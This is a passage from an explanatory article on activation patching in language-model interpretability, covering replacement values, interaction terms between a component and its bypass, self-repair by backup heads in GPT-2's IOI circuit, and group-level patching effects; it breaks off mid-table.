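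The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful. The version of the penalty restricted to particular directions has so far worked only in simple artificial settings.

### Reporting the choice

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit and its patching setting as a unit, and the setting includes how researchers obtained the replacement values. Readers therefore need details beyond the method's name. For a mean, they need to know which prompts were averaged, how many there were, and whether each token position had its own mean. For a counterfactual, they need the rule that turns one prompt into the other. For noise, they need its size, the tokens that received it, and the variation between random draws.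 An optimal constant depends on the training prompts and the loss, so readers need to know those too.

Miller and colleagues' experiments suggest that researchers should also report whether the patch replaces whole components or single connections, at which positions and in which direction, and whether it acts on the circuit or on everything outside it. They also suggest reporting the outcome measure, the order of averaging, and the spread of scores across prompts. Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report any divergence from natural activations that later layers don't ignore, and to test whether the effect of a patch changes with the context.

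A study should also state what question its replacement value was chosen to answer, so that readers can judge the choice. If the study claims that a component matters for the task in general, the result should hold under more than one replacement value, which researchers can easily check by repeating the experiment with a second one. If the claim is only about a particular contrast, such as singular against plural, getting a different result when the replacement value is zero doesn't count against the claim.

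## Why does a component's effect depend on the state of the rest of the model?

Researchers can measure very different effects for the same component even when they agree on the replacement value. In GPT-2 small, the Name Mover Head L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) copies the right name into the output in the IOI task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted its clean output into runs on three-name counterfactual prompts, the logit difference rose by 2.575 on average. When they replaced its clean output with the counterfactual output in the clean runs, the logit difference fell by only 0.294. The two experiments exchange the same pair of activations and differ only in which prompt the rest of the model is processing.

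The first figure is the head's PIE and the second is its NIE. The difference between them, −2.281, is the interaction term (INT), which is almost as large as the PIE.

### Deriving the interaction term

The later layers receive the component's own output and also everything that arrives by other routes, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. Each can have its clean or its counterfactual value, which makes four possible runs:

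| | Component's output clean | Component's output counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass clean** | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) |
| **Bypass counterfactual** | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a') |

The difference across the top row is the NIE, since noising changes the component while the bypass stays clean. The difference across the bottom row is the PIE. INT is the top difference minus the bottom one:

INT = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')]

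Rearranging gives NIE = PIE + INT.

The difference down the right-hand column, where the component keeps its counterfactual output, is the pure direct effect:

PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

Adding the NIE to the PDE cancels Y(a, M(a')) and leaves Y(a) − Y(a'), the total effect. Since NIE = PIE + INT, it follows that TE = PIE + PDE + INT. These equations hold for any four values of Y, so they require no assumption about the network.

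INT also equals the difference down the left column minus the difference down the right column. It therefore measures both how much the bypass changes the component's effect and how much the component changes the bypass's effect, so assigning it to the direct or the indirect effect is somewhat arbitrary.

Two toy cases show how much the NIE and PIE can differ. Suppose the component and its bypass each carry a signal on the clean prompt but not on the counterfactual prompt. The outcome is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

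| A right answer needs | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a') | NIE | PIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| both signals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If either the component's signal or the bypass's signal is enough to produce the answer, noising the component shows no effect, because the bypass still delivers the answer. Denoising it shows the full effect. The total effect of 1 is then counted in both the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the pure direct effect (PDE), and the interaction term (INT) of −1 removes the double count. If the model needs both signals, noising shows the full effect and denoising shows none, as with Pearl's patient who needed both the drug and aspirin. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two arrangements OR and AND circuits.

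### The route around every component

Each component in a transformer has a bypass because components add their outputs to the residual stream. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream that entered the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP block, it is the stream that the block reads, which continues past the block unchanged. In models such as Pythia, which run attention and the MLP block in parallel, a head's bypass also includes the output of the MLP block in its layer. Patching a component changes one term of the sum and leaves the other terms at their values from the original prompt.

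A component's effect depends on the rest of the model because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers apply nonlinear operations to the resulting sum. Addition alone would not create this dependence. For example, a normalisation step divides the stream vector by a measure of its size before each component receives it, so the same contribution is scaled down more when the rest of the stream is large. The softmax in the attention heads and the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks also make the effect of one contribution depend on the others.

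Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, studied networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. In the compressing half, each layer reads only the output of the layer before, so information has no route around a layer. They changed a group of input features, froze one layer at its original activations, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Nearly 100% disappeared for every layer, feature group and dataset, so mediation analysis couldn't distinguish between the layers. The same thing happens in a transformer if we patch the entire residual stream at every position. Patching anything smaller can distinguish between parts of the model, but it leaves a route around the patched part, and that part's effect may depend on what the route carries.

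### Which worries from medicine remain?

In medicine, this kind of structure can make an effect impossible to measure. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* when experiments can reveal the effect a treatment has through only some of its causal routes. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients may take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but the headaches do not.

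Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We would then have to give pneumonia two values at once, using its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. We can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkiller use and so need only one value.

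To prove that no experiment can settle the first kind of question, they compare two models, which we can picture as two populations of patients. Each population has three equally common types of patient. The table shows whether each type has some condition (1) or not (0), first without treatment and then with it.

| Patient type | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
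| B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, two-thirds of patients have the condition without treatment and one-third have it with treatment. A trial that observes each patient once therefore gives the same results in both. But treatment changes the outcome for every patient in the first population and for only a third of patients in the second. An effect that depends on a patient's outcomes both with and without treatment can therefore differ between the populations, even though the trial can't distinguish them.

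In a transformer, the stream that enters a layer is a recanting witness for every component in that layer, because it feeds both the component and the bypass around it. In Y(a, M(a')), the component's output must be computed from the counterfactual stream, produced by a', while the bypass carries the clean stream, produced by a.

Researchers in medicine can get around the problem by making an assumption that links the two conditions. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write it as

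Y(a, m) ⫫ M(a') for every m

The symbol ⫫ means "is statistically independent of". In the aspirin example, Pearl needed a patient's aspirin intake without the drug to be independent of their response with the drug. The assumption is called "cross-world" because it relates two situations that no patient is ever in at once.

The cross-world independence assumption can fail even when each situation looks unproblematic on its own. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A gene slows walking only in people who keep their natural knee, and causes bad scarring only in people who have surgery. Among patients who have surgery, the gene affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among the others, it affects quality of life only through walking speed. The gene is therefore not an ordinary confounder in either group, but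 it still violates the assumption because it links a patient's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery. In simulations of this example, with realistic settings and a yes-or-no outcome, the usual estimate differed from the true direct effect by as much as 0.04, which is small in absolute terms but was almost 70% of the effect.

Checking the cross-world assumption would require observing the same person with and without treatment and resetting everything in between. Researchers can routinely do this with a language model. If the two populations in the table were models, they would be easy to tell apart, because a researcher could observe each "patient" under both conditions. Researchers can therefore measure these effects in a language model despite the recanting witness and the cross-world assumption.

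However, part of the recanting witness problem remains. A patched run still combines a component's response to one prompt with a path around the component that carries information from another prompt, and the result depends on the combination. Running the model shows how large this interaction is, but not whether it belongs to the path through the component or the path around it.

The choice of replacement value can also reintroduce the cross-world problem. Some epidemiologists avoid the assumption by giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from a group instead of the value that person would have had. Andrews and Didelez note that the resulting direct and indirect effects measure something different and may not add up to the total effect. Patching in an activation from a random reference prompt is much like this random draw, so the results may not satisfy the equations above.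 Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that PIE and INT are undefined when the patched-in value is a mean. They are also undefined when it is zero, because both quantities require the component's own value on a matched counterfactual prompt.

Robins and Greenland showed that researchers can also separate the two effects if the direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a', m), is the same at every level m of the mediator. In medicine, researchers have to argue for this assumption from background knowledge, but in a language model we can test it by computing the difference at m = M(a) and at m = M(a'). Subtracting the second result from the first gives INT, so a nonzero INT shows that the assumption is false for that component and pair of prompts.

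### When is the interaction large?

The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how strongly the later computation curves between the four runs. Write δ_M for the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B for the change in its bypass. Let Ψ(z) be the outcome as a function of the stream z at the point where the component adds to it. The four runs give four values of z, which are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, if Ψ is smooth,

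INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

∇²Ψ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how the slope of Ψ in one direction changes as z moves in another. H̄ is the Hessian's average over the parallelogram, and the maximum in the second line is the Hessian's largest size there. The result applies to the usual parts of current language models, including softmax, normalisation and the smooth functions in their MLP blocks.

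For example, suppose the stream is a single number, equal to 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and Ψ(z) = z². The clean prompt adds 1 through the component and 3 through the bypass. The outcome is 16 with both additions, 1 with only the component's, 9 with only the bypass's and 0 with neither, so INT = 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. The formula gives the same result, since the second derivative of z² is 2 and 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. If the clean prompt added 2 through the component instead of 1, INT would be 12.

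INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if their downstream effects add. Whether the effects add depends partly on the outcome measure, because Ψ includes the step that turns the logits into an outcome. Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next words, and that the component and the bypass each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. On the logit scale, INT = 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The probability of "Mary" is 0.982 with both changes, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.5 with neither, so on the probability scale INT = 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28. A study that reports probabilities can therefore find an interaction where a study of logit differences in the same model would find none.

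The bound only limits how large the interaction can be, so a large change can still produce no interaction if the later computation is flat in the relevant directions. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of each of six heads from the IOI circuit from its clean to its counterfactual value, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The bound also helps explain the nearly additive effects that Vig and colleagues found with closely matched prompts.

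### How much do the rankings differ?

Researchers often use patching to choose which components to study, so it matters whether the NIE and PIE rank components the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each measure and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The Greater-Than task in the table uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Its counterfactual prompts replace 32 with 01.

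| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Model | Correlation of NIE and PIE ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names (pABC) | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names (pABC) | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
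| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the counterfactual. Swapping the names leaves the rankings nearly identical, while introducing three new names makes them diverge. We would expect this from the curvature result, since prompts that differ more tend to move both the component and the bypass further.

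The low correlations probably exaggerate the practical disagreement. On the pABC prompts, 98 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have an average PIE between −0.012 and 0.006. The order of these heads hardly matters, yet it strongly affects a correlation over all 144. But the heads with large effects also change rank, some by more than a hundred places.

### Why compiled models hide the problem

Benchmarks built from Tracr's compiled transformers, which have known algorithms, mostly lack this disagreement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a collection of small transformers for testing interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the magnitude of INT was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output.

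Tracr gives each variable in a program separate directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a mediator therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can occur only if one of these operations also uses something else that differs between the two prompts, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise, the effects of the mediator and the bypass add.

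In the 99 programs without interactions, NIE and PIE are the same, so noising and denoising agree on the score of each mediator. A search method can therefore score perfectly on these programs without being tested on the disagreement between noising and denoising found in GPT-2. A high score shows that the method can recover a known structure when effects add, which helps catch mistakes in the code or the answer key, but it is weak evidence that the method will find the right components in a trained language model. Benchmark designers could make the test harder by choosing more programs in which operations combine several changing variables, and by publishing INT alongside the answer key.

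### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit allows a better test because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of clean and pABC prompts. The table shows some of these effects in units of logit difference, with ranks from 1 (most positive) to 144 (most negative).

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
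|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name Mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L0H1 | Duplicate Token | −0.142 (139) | 0.181 (14) | 0.322 |
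| L0H10 | Duplicate Token | −0.012 (129) | 0.172 (16) | 0.184 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

The NIE understates the importance of the Name Mover Heads. In a counterfactual run, nothing else favours "Mary" over "John", so L9H9's clean output makes a large difference. In a clean run, the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss when that output is missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this backup compensation. Identifying which heads compensate takes experiments on several heads at once.

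The effect of L9H6 even changes sign. Inserting its clean output into a counterfactual run helps the model, but so does removing that output from a clean run. Someone who ranked heads by NIE and kept the top 26, the size of the known circuit, would discard L9H6, although it is one of the circuit's three Name Mover Heads. Ranking by absolute size would keep it, in ninth place, but would suggest that it works against the right answer. Such reversals also occur in epidemiology. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older people.

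The PIE misses a different part of the circuit. The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads detect that a name has occurred twice. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. Suppose we insert the signal that marks "John" as a repeat into a pABC run, where the prompt is about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Even if the signal redirects the Name Mover Heads, the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy. The score of "Mary" relative to "John" therefore barely changes, so a PIE near zero does not show that a head is unimportant.

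L8H6 is the most extreme case, ranking first by NIE but 133rd by PIE. It is one of the S-Inhibition Heads, which use the repetition signal to steer the Name Mover Heads. Its NIE is large because a clean run contains both the candidate names and the heads that select between them, whereas a counterfactual run lacks the right names.

A head can have a positive INT without relying on the rest of the model for its effect. The Negative Name Mover Head L10H7 also has a positive INT, but its PIE is strongly negative. It lowers the correct name's score by 1.614 in a counterfactual run and by 1.249 in a clean run, so the clean state offsets part of the reduction. PIE and INT together distinguish this head from the Duplicate Token Heads, but the sign of INT alone would not.

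### Remove the interaction or report it?

The PIE leaves out the interaction, but it is not a purer measure than the NIE in any absolute sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, which is true only when the counterfactual run is the baseline. As in the nurse example, swapping the labels "clean" and "counterfactual" turns the NIE into the PIE, with its sign reversed, and leaves INT unchanged. In the IOI circuit, ranking components by PIE would also miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

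A closer counterfactual reduces the interaction, but it also changes what the analysis measures. When the counterfactual only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the repetition detectors' outputs differ less between them. The NIE and PIE rankings then agree well, but all four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second with the pABC prompts. The swapped prompts therefore hide part of the mechanism that the pABC prompts were designed to reveal.

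Averaging the NIE and PIE would divide the interaction equally between the component and its bypass, and give both L10H0 and L8H6 a score of 0.60, even though L10H0 has its larger effect in a counterfactual run and L8H6 has almost none there. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, only methods that search over combinations of mediators are guaranteed to control fully for interactions, and such a search is impractical in large models.

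They propose to report INT as a result in its own right, following an argument from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that researchers usually treat this term as a nuisance, although it can describe a real biological process. One of their examples is acid reflux, which can lead to cancer through a mediator, inflammation of the oesophagus. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, which makes this pure interaction. Radiation, by contrast, can permanently damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility long after the exposure has ended. This is a pure indirect effect, because the mediator (the damage) continues to do harm without the original cause.

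The same distinction is useful in a language model. A component with a large PIE and an INT near zero has a similar effect whichever of the two prompts the rest of the model is processing. A component with a PIE near zero and a large INT has an effect only in the right context, so copying its activation into another prompt will probably do little. If INT is large and negative, removing the component from a clean run will understate the effect it can have.

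Measuring INT also takes fairly little compute. For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, noising every head separately takes 146 runs: one on each prompt and one for each of the 144 heads. Denoising every head as well takes another 144 runs, which roughly doubles the total and gives the PIE, NIE and INT of each head. A study that can include only one ranking can at least check the heads near the cut-off by both noising and denoising.

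The case for reporting INT is stronger than the case for using it as a guide to unknown circuits. The patterns in the IOI circuit are easy to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles, and because those roles are unusually distinct. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that the patterns may be harder to interpret in other models or tasks, where an interaction may mix several relationships. Averages can also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. A stronger test would be to use the interaction terms to predict the roles of heads in an unexplained circuit, then check the predictions with separate experiments.

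## Can single-component effects predict what a group of components does?

Researchers usually patch components one at a time, but many of their conclusions are about groups. For example, they keep the top-ranked components as a circuit, or replace everything outside a circuit to test its faithfulness. The effect of patching a group can differ from the sum of its members' separate effects.

### Splitting up a group's effect

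Write D(S) for the drop in the outcome when we noise every component in a set S during the same clean run. For a single component, D(A) is its NIE. For two components,

D(A, B) = D(A) + D(B) + xINT(A, B)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the last term the cross-interaction. In a run on the clean prompt, it equals the change in either component's effect once the other has been patched, because patching A after B lowers the outcome by a further D(A, B) − D(B). The interaction term INT instead compares a component's effect between runs on two different prompts.

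In the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, for example, the outcome is the average logit of the correct year endings minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Replacing MLP1 (blocks are numbered from zero) with its mean output lowers the outcome by 0.374, and replacing MLP2 the same way lowers it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but replacing both blocks lowers the outcome by 1.107. The cross-interaction is the difference, 0.216, so each block matters more when the other is replaced. MLP0 and MLP1 have a cross-interaction of −0.286. MLP1 uses what MLP0 writes, so replacing MLP0 already removes part of what MLP1 would have contributed.

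A group of three components has three pairwise cross-interactions and one that involves all three. In general,

D(S) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the members M of S, and the second over every subset T with at least two members. Each cross-interaction is

xINT(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R)

where R runs over all subsets of T, |T| is the number of components in T, and D of the empty set is 0. For two components this gives D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B), as before.

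Measuring every pair of components can still miss the effect of a larger group. Suppose three heads carry the same signal, any one of them is enough for a right answer, and the outcome is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Patching one or two heads changes nothing, so all the single effects and pairwise cross-interactions are 0. Patching all three lowers the outcome by 1, so the whole effect is in the three-way term.

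A complete decomposition requires measuring the outcome of patching every subset of components, which takes 2^N runs per pair of prompts for N components. That is about 67 million runs for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Testing every pair of the 144 heads takes only 10,296 joint runs, but it would miss the case of the three interchangeable heads.

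### Removing the circuit does more damage than removing every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues directly measured the effects of some groups of heads on the IOI task. They used the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for the single heads and replaced the chosen heads' outputs with their counterfactual outputs at every token position.

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
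| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the circuit's heads. Replacing every head also did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Replacing only the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 using unrounded values. The other heads help the model while the circuit is working, but once the circuit's heads have been replaced, they push it towards the wrong name, and replacing them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

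The 1.44 in the first row is also the circuit's faithfulness score, measured as performance lost. (It is larger than the 0.46 Wang and colleagues reported because they replaced heads with means and kept the circuit's heads only at particular positions.) The score is a group effect, so it includes every cross-interaction among the 118 heads. A score near zero would not show that those heads do nothing, since helpful and harmful effects can cancel.

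The score also describes the outside heads only while the circuit is intact. Replacing the circuit's heads has an effect of 4.75 if the outside heads are intact, but only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 if they have already been replaced. The circuit's effect is 129% of the effect of all 144 heads by the first measure and 61% by the second. A percentage for a circuit's importance therefore means little unless the study reports whether the other heads were intact.

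Cross-interactions between individual heads help explain how the circuit works. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head have negative cross-interactions, as we would expect from a chain in which later heads use information from earlier ones. The S-Inhibition Heads have positive cross-interactions with the two Negative Name Mover Heads. Replacing the Negative Name Mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in an otherwise clean run, but by only 0.62 once the S-Inhibition Head L8H6 has been replaced, so about half of L10H7's negative effect on the logit difference depends on L8H6.

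### How other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads by replacing all three Name Mover Heads and looking for heads whose effect on the output had grown. They kept eight heads that passed a 2% threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and named it the Hydra effect, though the general term is now self-repair.

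Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda published the most systematic early study of self-repair in 2024. They attributed part of the effect to normalisation, which rescales what remains in the residual stream after a component is removed, and part to MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head but do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

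More recent measurements show how well self-repair can hide a group's importance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set heads in GPT-2 small to zero on IOI prompts. The intact model's logit difference on these prompts was 2.57.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
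| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks unimportant while the other is present, and within each group the single-component effects add up fairly closely to the group's effect. The large interaction is between the groups, at 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. An analyst who checked only whether the single-component effects predicted the effect of the three Name Mover Heads would find good agreement and miss this interaction.

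The backup heads account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads directly favours the right name over the wrong one. When they removed the Name Mover Heads, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39.

The eight heads also differ from one another. Using counterfactual values, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads have been replaced, so they resemble Name Mover Heads that are always working rather than backups. The effect of L10H2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Mover Heads are replaced. The effect of L11H2 changes sign, from −0.36 in an otherwise clean run, where it pushes the output towards the wrong name, to 0.24 after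 the replacement.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues turned this kind of knockout into a general search, conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set, here the three Name Mover Heads, and the method ranks the other heads by how much more they matter without it:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits and output probabilities.
2. Set one candidate head to zero, run the model again and record how the logits change. Repeat for every candidate.
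3. Set the whole primary set to zero and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still at zero, set each candidate to zero in turn and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of each candidate's change in step 2 from the size of its change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a change is a weighted variance. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, then

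size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. A shift that is equal for all tokens has no effect on the model's predictions, and its size is 0. The method uses the whole output distribution and doesn't need to know the right answer. For 141 candidates it takes 284 runs per prompt.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always do this job. Suppose that the primary set provides a signal q, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is absent, and that the output depends on

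q + (1 − q) · b

where b is the activation of a backup head. While q is 1, b has no influence. Changing it has no effect, and the slope of the output with respect to b is 0, just as for a head that does nothing at all. Only when q is 0 does the output depend on b.

The change in a candidate's effect on the logits between steps 2 and 4 provably equals the sum of all the interactions that link the candidate to the primary set. With three primary heads there are seven such interactions, and the method gets their sum without measuring each one. This avoids the exponential search, but only for the one group that the analyst chose to remove.

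Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight documented backup heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Replacement value | AUC, single effects | AUC, conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Activation from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
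| Gaussian noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The advantage is large under every replacement value. The choice of primary set also matters. Sixteen other sets of three heads, matched to the Name Mover Heads in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model, gave an average AUC of only about 0.40. But when only eight of 141 heads count as correct, the AUC can be high even if several of the top-ranked heads are wrong. Under zero replacement, four of the top eight heads were documented backups.

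The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second answer key from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. The AUC on that key was 0.983, but the key contains only five heads. In another test, which used neither key, they removed the Name Mover Heads and held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, so the selected heads contribute to the repair.

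The evidence from other settings is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the scores agreed in direction with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 combinations of prompt template and primary set, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four main induction heads together with ten more heads that the method selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones. In three of the eight, choosing the ten heads by their single effects did even more damage.

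### Switching on or letting go?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most "backup" components are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time and stop when it is removed. The word "backup" suggests instead that they switch on when another component fails. A single knockout can't distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states.

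Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons between their value on the prompt (λ = 1) and their value on its partner (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions supported the answer. A component that switches on should do nothing until λ passes some threshold. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

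support = own contribution + γλ, with γ below 0

Of the 81 neurons and directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the support at λ = ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the range. The result comes from one task, and the candidates were chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

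A separate experiment by Gong and colleagues fits this account. When they reduced the output of the Name Mover Heads in four equal steps, the size of the backup heads' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, with no sign of a threshold. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of change in Pythia-410M. As it removed ten retrieval heads one after another, the net response of the backup heads grew, and the heads that normally suppress the copied answer did so less and less, until they had almost stopped.

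Under either account, the main component's single effect understates its contribution, but the accounts predict different results for partial interventions. A counterweight responds in proportion to any disturbance, so the result of even a mild patch includes some compensation.

### States that patching one component never reaches

Single effects can also leave an interaction undetermined because of where the experiments take the model. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a later component B. Summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b, and suppose that B computes b = 2a. On the clean prompt, a = 1 and b = 2. Here are two hypotheses about the model's output:

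- Y₁ = a + b
- Y₂ = a + b + 3(a − 1)(b − 2a)

If we patch A, B recomputes its output, so b − 2a stays at 0. If we patch B, A keeps its clean value, so a − 1 stays at 0. The extra term is 0 in both cases, so patching one component at a time cannot distinguish the hypotheses. Joint patching can distinguish them because it sets both outputs in the same run. With a = 3 and b = 5, the first hypothesis predicts 8 and the second predicts 2.

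Kadu and colleagues calculated how many such differences can stay hidden. With two components, a polynomial of degree three or less has ten coefficients. If every connection is a straight line, single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves three (30%) undetermined. With k components, there are (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 coefficients, and single patches determine 1 + 3k combinations. Five components have 56 coefficients and 16 determined combinations, so 71.4% remains undetermined.

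These percentages are shares of possible hypotheses in an idealised setting, not of interactions in a real model. They assume exactly linear connections, one number per component and a cubic output. If the connection is instead a normalisation step, only polynomial terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and if it is a softmax function, none can.

In trained models, single patches gave weak evidence about interactions. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention-layer outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses, because the connections were not exactly straight. But in 171 runs, the interaction term suggested by the connection was over ten times larger, in mean square, on jointly patched states than on singly patched ones. In 180 runs, this ratio was larger than for 95% of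 randomly chosen terms. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it shows only how visible such an interaction would be if the model had one.

### The four-run test

To find out whether the interaction is actually there, Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test. Let u and v be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for a component's clean output. The test compares four runs:

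| | B held at its clean output | B set to v |
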